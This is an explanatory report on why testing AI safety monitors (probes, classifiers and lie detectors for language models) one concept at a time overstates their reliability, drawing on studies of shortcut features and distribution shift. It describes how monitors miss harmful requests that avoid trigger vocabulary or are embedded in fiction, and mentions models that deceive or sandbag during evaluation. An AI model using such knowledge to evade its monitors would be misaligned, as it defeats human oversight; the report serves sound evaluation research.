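# Why testing AI monitors on one concept at a time overstates their reliability

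## Monitors, concepts and what a single-concept test measures

An AI monitor scores a model's inputs, its outputs or the numbers it computes in between for something the operators want to catch, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a statement that the model represents internally as false. Most of the monitors in this report watch language models, the systems behind chatbots, which read and write text in word-sized pieces called tokens. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but the training fails often enough that companies add monitors as a further defence. Google, for example, runs monitors on requests to its Gemini models (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

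Before developers rely on a monitor, they usually test it on one concept at a time. A concept is any property of an example, including the one the monitor should detect (the target concept) and others such as topic, length or wording. The testers gather examples in which the target concept is clearly present and others in which it is clearly absent, and count how often the monitor tells them apart. Real traffic also includes harder cases, such as harmful requests placed inside stories or long pieces of code, and harmless requests that use alarming words. A monitor that does well on the clear examples may do much worse on these, in which case the test overstates its reliability.

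### Three kinds of monitor

A content classifier reads text and returns a verdict on it. Some are small models trained for the purpose, while others are general language models given an instruction. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, append the user's request to a fixed prompt, send both to a language model and read its answer. But running a second model of comparable ability on every request can double the bill.

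An activation probe avoids most of that expense. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes them as its input. The model computes them anyway, so the extra work is tiny. The simplest design is the linear probe, for which Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a typical recipe. One picks a layer and averages its activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt. The result is a vector x of between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers, depending on the model. The probe's score is then

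score = w · x + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. The expression w · x means that each number is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up. Training consists of finding the w and b that give high scores to the examples labelled harmful and low scores to the rest.

The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an example lies. Only movement along w changes the score, so any feature that pushes the activations in that direction raises it, whether or not that feature is the target concept. If most of the harmful training examples were also commands, the best-fitting w will probably point partly towards commands, and a harmless command will then score higher than it should. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut or a spurious correlate, meaning that it occurs with the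 target concept in the training data but is not that concept.

A lie detector is a monitor that scores whether a model is asserting what it believes to be false. Lie detectors are defined by this target, and many of them are probes. Reading the text alone is a weak defence against a model that deceives on purpose or hides its abilities during an evaluation, and *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) gives this as the reason to look inside the model. Lie detectors are especially hard to test because testers have to know what the model believes before they can call an answer a lie. To deal with this, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used the MASK benchmark, which puts each question to the model twice. The first version is neutral, such as asking what year the Eiffel Tower was completed. The second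 adds pressure, such as a boss who insists on the wrong year. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly the first time, so that a wrong answer under pressure counted as dishonesty and not ignorance.

### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

To turn scores into decisions, someone sets a threshold and flags everything above it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that the monitor wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful examples that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, so neither figure means much without the other. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful. Unlike the two error rates, it depends directly on how common harm is. A monitor with a false positive rate of 1% has high precision if half of all requests are harmful, but very low precision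 if only one in ten thousand is.

Researchers often prefer a measure that needs no threshold, the AUROC (some papers write AUC). It is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. But a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a threshold chosen on one set of examples will work on another. Tsatsos trained probes for four models on XSTest, a set of prompts that puts the same alarming words into harmless and harmful requests ("How can I kill a Python process?" against the same question about a person). The probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on kinds of prompt left out of their training, and 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench, a benchmark that other researchers built using a different method. A threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught between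 19% and 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, because those prompts received lower scores overall.

A comparison between two monitors also has to hold the false positive rate equal, because a monitor with a looser threshold can catch more harmful prompts just by flagging more prompts. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026) compares a monitor that read the model's internal state just before the reply with the model's own refusals. At the same false positive rate, the monitor caught 44% of harmful prompts and the refusals caught 32%.

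### What a test of one concept leaves out

A single-concept evaluation varies the target concept and either ignores the other concepts in the examples or holds them fixed. Researchers who try to find concepts inside neural networks also typically evaluate each one in isolation, under an unstated assumption that concepts are independent, as Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. In a test for harmful requests, for example, if the testers ignore wording and the harmful examples happen to share a vocabulary, a monitor can pass by responding to the vocabulary. If they hold wording fixed by writing every example as a short plain question, the monitor can't pass that way, but the test doesn't show how it handles requests in any other form.

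In *ICON decomposition* (2026), Rane, Simnacher and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring correlations between concepts. They simulated images from a set of concepts, so that they knew which ones influenced a neural network's internal representations, and used linear probes to judge how much each concept mattered. As the correlation between the irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that the probes assigned to the irrelevant ones rose by a factor of 8 to 12. They found the same pattern in a classifier of skin-cancer photographs. The classifier had never seen a microscope lens in a picture, so it could not have learned to rely on one, yet the probe's score for the lens rose as the lens and melanoma appeared together more often in the audit data. These experiments examined which concepts a network uses and did not measure a monitor's error rate, but the same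 problem applies to monitors, because a probe that looks at one concept alone cannot separate it from whatever accompanies it in the data.

For monitors, it helps to keep apart three things that a single-concept test can miss, because each calls for a different kind of test.

**Co-occurrence** is the presence of two or more concepts in the same example. A monitor may correctly flag a request for malware and ignore ordinary fiction, yet miss a short story whose hero explains how to write malware. To detect this failure, testers have to build examples that contain both concepts and compare the results with those for each concept alone.

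A distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a monitor and the data it receives in use. A **joint shift** is one in which several concepts, or the correlations between them, change together. It can occur even when the test included every combination of concepts, because their proportions can change. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four basic shifts: a correlation between an attribute and the label that disappears, an attribute that was rare in training, a label that was rare in training, and an attribute that was absent from training. Half of the 12 datasets examined in the paper combined at least two of these shifts, so a test that changes one thing at a time leaves out much of what happens.

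**Within-concept variety** is the range of forms a single concept can take. Lies, for instance, include denying a fact, inventing an excuse and misreporting one's own intentions. If a detector is trained and tested only on denials of fact, its error rate on the other kinds of lies is unknown. Testing it on every topic and writing style would not reveal those errors if all the lies were still denials of fact.

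### Accuracy as a sum over cells

A little arithmetic connects the three. Sort the examples into cells, where a cell is one combination of concept values, such as "harmful, and written as an instruction". Let p(c) be the share of the data that falls in cell c, and a(c) the monitor's accuracy within it. Then

overall accuracy = the sum, over all cells c, of p(c) × a(c)

This weighted average shows the three ways a score can fall between a test and real use. The shares p(c) can change while the monitor's accuracy in each cell stays the same. The accuracy a(c) can drop in some cell. Or real use can include a cell that was empty in the test, for which the test gave no value of a(c).

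The literature on distribution shift makes similar divisions. *Mind the GAP* (2024) defines a subpopulation shift as a change in the weights of a fixed set of groups, where the new weights are unknown during training. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits an average drop in performance into one part due to different inputs and another due to a different relation between inputs and outcomes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits the drop into three parts. In its example, a model that predicts from census data whether people have a job was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the people who were already hard to classify in West Virginia. People with the same characteristics may have different chances of a job in the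 two states. Or Maryland may have kinds of people who were rare or missing in the training data. In the first case, reweighting the old data may be enough, while the other two tend to require new data or new variables.

How we divide a drop in accuracy between lower accuracy within cells and a change in their shares depends on how finely we draw the cells. Suppose a lie detector is good at catching denials of fact and bad at catching invented excuses, and excuses are more common in use than in the test. If all lies share one cell, accuracy within that cell falls, but if each kind of lie has its own cell, only the shares change. Cai and colleagues concede that their own method similarly draws a somewhat arbitrary line between harder known examples and new ones. So the decomposition can describe a drop, but it can't by itself identify which concepts matter.

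If accuracy within each cell stays the same, a test overstates a monitor's accuracy exactly when deployment puts more weight than the test did on cells where the monitor is weak. If deployment puts less weight on those cells, the test understates the monitor's accuracy. If the monitor is equally accurate in every cell, the weights don't matter. This is the only case in which a single-concept test is a fair guide whatever the traffic looks like.

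The false positive rate of Tsatsos's probes varied widely with the choice of cells. At their default threshold, the probes flagged between 0% and 3% of ordinary harmless instructions, such as a request for health tips, and between 29% and 42% of prompts that sound harmful but that OR-Bench labels as safe. Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones are known as hard negatives, and changing their share of the test set could produce almost any false positive rate between those extremes. A set made up entirely of hard negatives would overstate the rate for everyday traffic, while a set without any would understate it for a community of security researchers.

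Since the weights in deployment are hard to know in advance, some researchers report worst-cell accuracy, the accuracy in the cell where the monitor does worst (the shift literature calls this worst-group accuracy). A weighted average can never be lower than its lowest term, so overall accuracy can't fall below this figure however the same cells are reweighted. Overall accuracy can be high even when worst-cell accuracy is very low. In one collection of chest X-rays that Yang and colleagues used, the largest group made up 88.5% of the training data and the smallest 0.2%. On a test set with those proportions, a classifier could get every case in the smallest group wrong and lose only 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy. Research on algorithmic fairness found the same problem with averages over demographic groups.

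### A detector that responds only to vocabulary

Suppose a monitor for cyberattack requests flags a request if and only if it contains security vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload". It therefore misses every harmful request without such words and wrongly flags every harmless request that contains them. Its developers test it on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, where 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones contain the vocabulary. They then deploy it on a service used by many programmers, where harmful requests are rare, security vocabulary is common and half of the attackers avoid it.

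| | Test | Harm rarer, vocabulary as in the test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with vocabulary | 450 | 18 | 10 |
| Harmful, without | 50 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless, with vocabulary | 50 | 998 | 1,980 |
| Harmless, without | 450 | 8,982 | 8,000 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 80.1% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 19.8% |
| Precision | 90% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
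| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The detector is the same in the first and last columns, with 100% accuracy in two cells and 0% in the other two. But the share of requests in the two cells it gets wrong rises from 10% to 19.9%, so its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 80.1%. In the last column, half of the harmful requests get through, and 10 of the 1,990 requests it flags are harmful.

The middle column separates the effect of rarity from the effect of changed vocabulary. In that column, harm is as rare as in deployment, but the vocabulary is associated with harm exactly as it was in the test. Precision still falls from 90% to 1.8%. Rarity alone therefore causes most of the loss of precision, and a developer who knew the true rate of harm could have calculated the drop to 1.8% from the test. The changed vocabulary causes the further drop to 0.5% and the entire rise in both error rates. The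 developer could not have predicted these changes from the test's overall figures.

Accuracy is also a poor summary here because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.8% of the deployment traffic correctly.

The detector's AUROC is 0.90 on the whole test set but 0.5, which is chance, within pairs that match in vocabulary. This is because it gives a harmful and a harmless request the same score if both contain security words or both lack them. All of its apparent skill comes from comparing harmful requests that contain security words with harmless ones that don't. If the developers had tested only on those two cells, the detector would have scored 100%. They would have seen the problem immediately if they had reported all four cells separately, even with only 50 examples in each of the other two.

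### Why testers use clear cases, and what the results establish

There are good reasons to build test sets from clear positives and clear negatives. The most pressing is that harmful requests are rare. At the rate of harm in the example above, a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about two harmful ones, far too few for a useful measurement. Testers therefore collect harmful examples separately and often make the two classes equal in size, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did with their test sets for spam and dishonesty. Clear cases are also easier to label, and they let a researcher test for one property without interference from another. Removing the questions to which the model didn't know the answer served this purpose, but a deployed lie detector will encounter both lies and honest mistakes.

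Medical researchers have faced the same choice for decades. In *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016) describe a study of hearing screening for children starting school. Hearing loss was so rare that the researchers had to recruit confirmed cases and healthy controls separately. This design can estimate how many cases a test catches and how many healthy people it clears, but it can't directly give the share of positive results that are correct, because the researchers chose how many cases to include. The estimates also tend to be too high, because patients recruited this way are often "the sickest of the sick", as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* puts it, and the controls are the healthiest of the healthy. The review gives the same warning about medical AI, since real patients may have other diseases as well, or conditions that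 only resemble the one being tested for.

The clear-case study is still useful. *The architecture of diagnostic research* (Sackett, 2002) treats it as the first stage in a sequence. It is quick and fairly cheap, and a failure makes the harder studies unnecessary, since a test that can't tell severe cases from healthy people is unlikely to do better with doubtful ones. A success shows promise under ideal conditions. For a monitor, success means that the score has some association with the target concept, at least in data like the test data. The study also allows a fair comparison of two monitors on those data, but it doesn't establish an error rate for any other data.

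Sackett's main example is a blood test for weakness of the heart's left ventricle. In the earliest study, patients' results did not overlap with those of normal controls, and the investigators called the test a useful diagnostic aid. Later investigators tried it on 126 people whose family doctors suspected heart failure, the group for whom a doctor would order it. The test looked much less promising in this group, and these investigators concluded that routine use was unlikely to improve diagnosis.

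Even among real patients, a diagnostic sign can be more informative in one group than in another. Sackett cites data on tenderness in the lower right of the abdomen in more than 2,000 patients with suspected appendicitis. In primary care, 89% of the patients without appendicitis lacked this tenderness. On hospital wards only 16% did, because family doctors tended to refer patients who had it, including those who turned out not to have appendicitis. Finding the tenderness multiplied the odds of appendicitis by eight in primary care but left them unchanged in hospital. Similarly, if a second AI monitor checked only what a first one had flagged, and both responded to the same cue, the second monitor's flags would add little information.

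## A controlled test of probes on four correlated concepts

Mueller and colleagues tested whether a probe detects one concept alone or also responds to whatever accompanies it. They generated their own sentences, so they knew every relevant concept in each one and could set how often two concepts occurred together. Nobody can control that in patient records or real traffic.

They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that builds sentences from templates and word lists, and used it to produce 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, fantasy, news or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science.

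By default the four concepts are independent. To correlate two of them, usually science and positive sentiment, the researchers oversampled sentences that contained both, raising the correlation in steps from 0 to 1. They did this only in the training data and kept the concepts independent in the test set, so a probe that had learned to treat cheerful wording as a sign of science would do worse on the test set than on data that shared the training correlation.

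The researchers ran the sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained a separate linear probe for each concept value, such as past tense or positive sentiment, on the activations of each model's middle layer. They compared the probes with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation vector as a longer list of numbers, called features, many of which are zero for any given text. Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels, and its users hope that each feature will match one concept.

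### How well the probes separated the concepts

The main measure was the mean correlation coefficient, which is the test-set correlation between each concept and its best feature, averaged over all concepts. The best feature is the one that correlates most strongly with the concept in the training data. A probe's only output is its score, so the score takes the place of the best feature. A value of 1 means that every concept has a feature or probe that tracks it perfectly.

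Each probe was almost perfectly accurate on its own concept and at chance on the other three. The probes' mean correlation coefficient held steady until the training correlation reached about 0.5, then declined, falling sharply from 0.9. They beat the sparse autoencoders at every training correlation up to 0.9. The researchers repeated the experiment with a different pair, past tense and passive voice, and found much the same pattern.

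Two further measures showed why the autoencoders did worse. Disentanglement describes how far a feature is specific to one concept. One trains a classifier to predict the concepts from the features, works out how much each feature contributes to predicting each concept, and turns a feature's contributions into shares R₁, R₂ and so on that add up to 1. Then

disentanglement = 1 + the sum of R × log R over all concepts

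where the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. With four concepts, a feature that helps to predict only one of them scores 1, a feature that helps equally with two scores 0.5, and a feature that helps equally with all four scores 0. Completeness applies the same formula in the other direction, to the shares that different features have in predicting a single concept. It is 1 if one feature does all the work.

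The autoencoders had high disentanglement, meaning that most features responded to only one concept, but low completeness, meaning that each concept was spread over many features. Predicting a concept nearly as well as possible generally took about ten features. A monitor that used a single feature would therefore miss part of its target, even if that feature responded to nothing else.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that, with a good method, spurious correlates may not be a concern unless the correlation is nearly complete. But their test was easy, because tense and voice are visible in a sentence's wording and the grammar used a limited set of words for each domain and sentiment. Harmful intent is probably harder to read from a model's activations, which makes a probe more likely to rely on a correlated concept instead, as a calculation below shows.

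### Steering a feature moved other concepts

The researchers then used the features to steer the models, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to push its output towards a concept. They took the feature that best matched a concept, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how far every concept moved.

Pushing a feature changed the target concept as intended, but it also changed many unrelated ones. The researchers defined a feature's selectivity as the size of its effect on the target divided by the summed effects on all values of the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the autoencoder, the model and the training correlation. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so each of these moves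 about half as far as the target on average. Some of the side effects may be due to the strength of the push, which took the feature far outside its normal range.

Pairs of features, however, barely interacted. When the researchers steered two at once, the sum of the two separate effects predicted at least 98% of the variation in the outcome. So the side effects arise because each feature moves several concepts by itself, not because features interfere with one another. Showing that two features don't interact is therefore not enough to show that either one is specific to one concept.

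This result matters more for controlling a model than for detecting something in it. A monitor only reads activations, so its score doesn't depend on what would happen if someone pushed them along the same direction. But an operator who steers a model towards honesty needs to know whether the change also affects its tone or accuracy.

Detection and control can even depend on different parts of a model. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced which features of Gemma-2-2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any of the next tokens. Removing the features that mattered only to the next token changed that token every time but barely changed the probe's score. The separation was less complete for a truthfulness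 probe, where removing the features that mattered only to the probe changed the next token in a quarter of cases.

### Why the worse probe can score higher

A small calculation shows how a correlated test can favour a probe that relies on a shortcut. Let y be the target concept and s the shortcut. Each is +1 or −1 equally often, and they agree in 90% of examples, in both the training data and the test. The activations contain a noisy reading of each:

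x1 = y + noise
x2 = s + noise

The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. We build the probe in one of the simplest ways, by taking the average activations of the positive examples and subtracting the average of the negative ones. For x1 the averages are +1 and −1, a difference of 2. For x2 they are +0.8 and −0.8, because s matches y 90% of the time and opposes it 10% of the time, so the difference is 1.6. Dividing both differences by 2 gives the weights:

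score = x1 + 0.8 × x2

The probe flags an example if the score is above zero. For a positive example, the score averages 1.8 if s agrees with y and 0.2 if it doesn't. The noise in the score is normal, with a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.8²), or about 1.28. The probe is therefore correct with probability Φ(1.8/1.28) = 92.0% when s agrees with y and Φ(0.2/1.28) = 56.2% when it doesn't, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Negative examples give the same figures by symmetry.

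| | x1 + 0.8 × x2 | x1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| y and s agree | 92.0% | 84.1% |
| y and s disagree | 56.2% | 84.1% |
| Test (agree 90% of the time) | 88.4% | 84.1% |
| Use, y and s independent (50%) | 74.1% | 84.1% |
| Use, correlation reversed (10%) | 59.8% | 84.1% |

A developer who compared the two probes on the test would choose the one with the shortcut, because it scores four points higher. Once the shortcut and the target become independent, that probe scores ten points lower than the other. But the shortcut still improves accuracy as long as it agrees with the target in more than 78% of real traffic.

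The check that Mueller and colleagues ran on their probes would expose the problem. It measures how well each probe predicts the wrong concept, s, on data where y and s are independent. The score x1 + 0.8 × x2 predicts s correctly 67.9% of the time, while x1 alone does no better than chance.

How much a probe relies on a shortcut also depends on how clearly the activations show the target and on the training method. Suppose the noise were a quarter as large, so that x1 alone would be right more than 99.99% of the time. The class averages would not change, so the probe above would still give x2 a weight of 0.8 and get only 73.4% right when y and s disagree. Linear discriminant analysis also accounts for how much each reading varies within a class. It would give x2 a weight of 0.59 at the original noise level but only 0.12 at the lower one. At the lower level, it would be right 99.98% of the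 time even when y and s disagree. Mueller and colleagues trained their probes by logistic regression, which can also favour the cleaner reading. Their probes probably withstood a correlation of 0.5 because of this and because the concepts were easy to read.

### A proof that accurate probes still use correlated features

In the calculation, the shortcut carried extra information about the target in the training data, so a probe used it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe can use a shortcut even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

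The setup was designed to favour the probe as much as possible. The activations split neatly into features that depend on the concept and features that don't, and the concept's features alone separate the positive and negative examples without error. The probe is a maximum-margin classifier, which picks the separating boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples. Logistic regression without any penalty on large weights approaches the same boundary if it runs long enough on separable data. The only further condition is that the other features also separate positives from negatives among the examples nearest to the boundary based on the concept's features alone.

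The proof starts from the clean probe, which uses only the concept's features, and adds a small weight on the others. The nearest examples move further from the boundary, because the other features favor the correct label for them. Some of the remaining examples may move closer, but they started further away, so a small enough change doesn't make any of them the new nearest example. The margin is therefore wider, which means the clean probe was not the maximum-margin one, and the probe that training produces must put some weight on the other features.

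Suppose a probe is trained on four examples, each written as a pair of numbers with the concept's feature first and an unrelated feature second. The positives are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negatives are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first number classifies all four correctly, and its boundary is a distance of 1 from the nearest examples. A probe that adds the two numbers also classifies all four correctly, and its distance is √2, or about 1.41, which is the largest possible. Training to maximize this distance therefore gives the unrelated feature as much weight as the concept's feature. On a new positive example, (1, −1), the first probe is still correct, but the second gives a score of exactly zero and cannot classify it.

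Kumar and colleagues were mainly concerned with methods that use a probe to find a concept in a model and then erase it. If the probe's direction is slanted, erasing it also removes information that the model needs. They tested this on a classifier that did not rely on negation words to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Repeated attempts to erase negation reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of correlation they tried except zero.

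They also proposed a spuriousness score to measure the damage. They divide the classifier's accuracy on examples that break the usual correlation by the accuracy of a clean classifier, which in practice they train on a subset where the other concept never varies. The score is the distance between this ratio and 1. For the shortcut probe in the table, the ratio is 56.2/84.1, so the score is 0.33.

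### What accuracy reveals about a probe's target

A perfect AUROC doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Suppose the target and a nuisance (an unrelated property that may be correlated with it) are each 0 or 1, and a probe's score is the target plus half the nuisance. Positives then score 1 or 1.5 and negatives score 0 or 0.5, so every positive ranks above every negative, but the score still changes whenever the nuisance does. Klein (2026) makes this argument in *Decodability Is Not Validity* and then measures the effect in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

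One experiment used restaurant reviews. The target was whether the reviewer liked the service, and the nuisance was whether they liked the food. Klein trained many linear probes, with different methods and on different layers, on data in which the two opinions agreed 90% of the time. He then measured how much each probe depended on the nuisance, using reviews that people had edited to reverse only the opinion of the food. He divided the change in the probe's score by the usual distance between the two classes. In the worked example this ratio would be 0.8, because flipping s moves the score by 1.6 and the classes are 2 apart.

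In Qwen, the probes that were statistically tied with the best one in AUROC had ratios from 0.54 to 0.83. For some of them, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite verdict. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.97 on data with the training correlation, but the leading probes had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.69 on reviews that praised one thing and criticised the other. The edit results come from only 86 pairs of reviews, but larger samples from other data gave results in the same direction. When a language model changed the gender of the person in a biography, the scores of probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses almost perfectly moved by 9% to 42% of the distance between the classes.

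Klein also separated the effect of the training data from any natural link between the two properties. In ordinary product reviews, negation words such as "not" are more common in negative reviews, while first-person words such as "I" are equally common in both. When he gave both kinds of words the same artificial correlation with sentiment, the probes came to depend on first-person words at least as much as on negation. A developer therefore can't list the likely shortcuts just from what normally goes with the concept. Probes can also learn accidental correlations from the way someone assembled the dataset, and datasets of harmful requests contain such correlations too.

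Similar evidence comes from image recognition. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of a standard image network. For each object, they then trained a second probe without showing it the object. For horses, for example, the positive examples were pictures without a horse that the first probe had wrongly flagged. When tested on the real objects, the first probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second 74%, where chance is 50%. Features that merely accompany an object can evidently account for most of a probe's accuracy above chance.

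In another test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced each picture's background with a random one, and the accuracy of the standard probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. Part of this drop may come from the artificial pictures, since even probes trained to respond to the object's own pixels reached at most about 61% on them. Probes built from the difference of class averages did slightly worse than the standard ones, at 53.5%, and did not improve with more training data. The researchers attribute this to the averaging. If 99 of 100 positive examples share a background feature, the one exception hardly changes the average, but a classifier can shift its boundary to accommodate it.

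### Auditing several concepts together

Accuracy can't show what a probe responds to, and an auditor who checks its score against one suspected shortcut at a time can wrongly flag a probe that doesn't use the shortcut. In the worked example, fitting the score of the probe that reads only x1 to s alone gives a slope of 0.8, only because s usually matches y. Fitting the score to y and s together gives the correct slope for s, which is 0. For the shortcut probe, the joint fit gives slopes of 1 for y and 0.8 for s, which are its true weights.

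ICON, the method of Rane and colleagues, extends this idea to whole layers of a network. It analyses all the labelled concepts and the outcome together, and measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains given the others. When two correlated concepts could explain the same variation, ICON assigns it to the one that contributes more. In their simulation, stronger correlations multiplied the importance that single-concept probes gave to irrelevant concepts, but raised ICON's figures for those concepts by a factor of 1.2 at most.

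The researchers also applied ICON to a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy (chance was 50%). Single-concept probes pointed to sex, body mass index and several other traits, while ICON attributed the network's final layer mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex was no longer correlated with drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. This sample was also smaller, which may have contributed to the fall, but the result fits ICON's finding better than the probes' findings.

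An auditor testing a monitor may not need the full ICON method. ICON's advantage was in layers with many numbers. When the output was a single number, like a monitor's score, ordinary multiple regression was marginally more accurate. Both methods can only assess concepts that someone has thought to label. ICON also measures how much variation remains unexplained, which can indicate that the list of concepts is incomplete but not which ones are missing. The unexplained variation also includes any concept that the network encodes nonlinearly.

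### What balanced data and sparse shift autoencoders repair

The most direct remedy is to break the correlation in the training data. In the worked example, if s agreed with y only half the time, the class averages of x2 would be equal and its weight would be zero. Klein found that after training on data in which the target and the nuisance were independent, the best probes for occupation and for product reviews shifted little overall when only the nuisance changed. The restaurant probes also improved, but some still shifted by up to 0.28 of the distance between the classes. In those models the directions for food and service lay close together, so a probe for one partly measured the other even without a correlation in the training data.

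Balancing the whole dataset doesn't always stop a maximum-margin probe from using an unrelated feature. In the four-example case above, the unrelated feature is positive in one of the two positive examples and one of the two negative examples, so the data are balanced. The trained probe still uses the feature because it matches the label in the two examples nearest the boundary. The difference of averages gives it no weight. To protect a maximum-margin probe, developers would have to balance the examples near the boundary as well as the whole dataset.

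Balancing also requires labels for the nuisance. Developers who have these labels for only part of their data can use them to choose between trained probes. Klein chose probes by their AUROC on examples where the target and the nuisance conflict, instead of by their overall AUROC. In every case where the probe chosen by overall AUROC was sensitive to the nuisance, this reduced the sensitivity by 0.02 to 0.15. It lowered overall AUROC by no more than 0.012 on average.

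Sparse shift autoencoders are designed for cases where nobody has labelled the concepts. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) train the autoencoder on the difference between the activations of two texts. Two descriptions of a pair of glasses, for instance, may differ in colour and material but not in shape. The autoencoder has to explain each difference with as few changes as possible. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, it then recovers the individual concepts, apart from their order and scale. The most important assumptions are that the model represents concepts as directions in its activations and that no two concepts always change together. Concepts can still be correlated, as long as some pairs of texts differ in one but not the other.

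In Joshi and colleagues' test with correlated concepts, the sparse shift autoencoder reached a mean correlation coefficient of 0.90, against 0.77 for a linear probe and 0.58 for a large ready-made sparse autoencoder. Mueller and colleagues found that its scores stayed level across the whole range of training correlations, although the probes scored higher until the correlation reached 0.9. On more natural data, probes trained with labels scored higher. Joshi and colleagues report 0.90 for the probe and 0.62 for their method on refusals, and 1.00 and 0.71 on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Steering with the method also still had side effects, with an average selectivity between 0.29 and 0.50 in Mueller and colleagues' experiments.

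## Probes for harmful requests that learned the wording of the test data

Researchers who train a probe for harmful requests can't set the correlations between concepts as Mueller and colleagues did. They usually combine a public collection of harmful prompts with a public one of harmless prompts. Different people wrote the two collections for different purposes, so the prompts differ in style as well as harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated what probes learn from such data.

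The researchers used seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They took the last layer's activations at the last token of each prompt and used them to train probes. The probes were support vector machines, a type of maximum-margin classifier. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless collection of prompts, holding back a fifth of the examples for testing. The probes were more than 98% accurate on the held-back examples, as in earlier work.

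The researchers then tested probes on collections of prompts that had not been used in training. They trained two probes for each model, both with harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The harmful prompts came from BeaverTailsEval for one probe and ForbiddenQuestions for the other. These 14 probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. The probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions did worst, catching at most 7.5% in HarmBench and 15.2% in AdvBench.

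The probes of Wang and colleagues also wrongly flagged 4.8% to 20.8% of the prompts in Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. A threshold that is too high for the new data can lower the catch rate, as with Tsatsos's probes, but it would not explain these false alarms. Nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones, so at the threshold used they did worse than random flagging. One possible reason is that BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mostly of questions, while most prompts in Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench are commands. A probe that had learned to associate questions with harm would let HarmBench's commands through and flag some of Dolly's questions.

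### Experiments on vocabulary, content and form

In the first of three follow-up experiments, Wang and colleagues checked whether a classifier needs a model's activations to pass the original test. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which count words and short word sequences and estimate how much more common each is in harmful prompts than in harmless ones. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on held-out examples, and most exceeded 95%. Vocabulary alone is therefore nearly enough to pass the test. This doesn't prove that the probes relied on vocabulary, since two classifiers can give the same answers for different reasons.

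In the second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replace the dangerous words in each harmful request with harmless ones, without changing the grammar or length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful requests together with Alpaca or Dolly wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as harmful.

The paper is ambiguous about what "correctly" means here. The score must be the share of cleaned requests that the probes called harmless, because Wang and colleagues describe the high scores in their next experiment as harmless text correctly identified. But they also predict that a probe which understood harm would score lower on the cleaned requests, which makes sense only if the score is the share flagged as harmful. On that reading, the low scores would count in the probes' favour.

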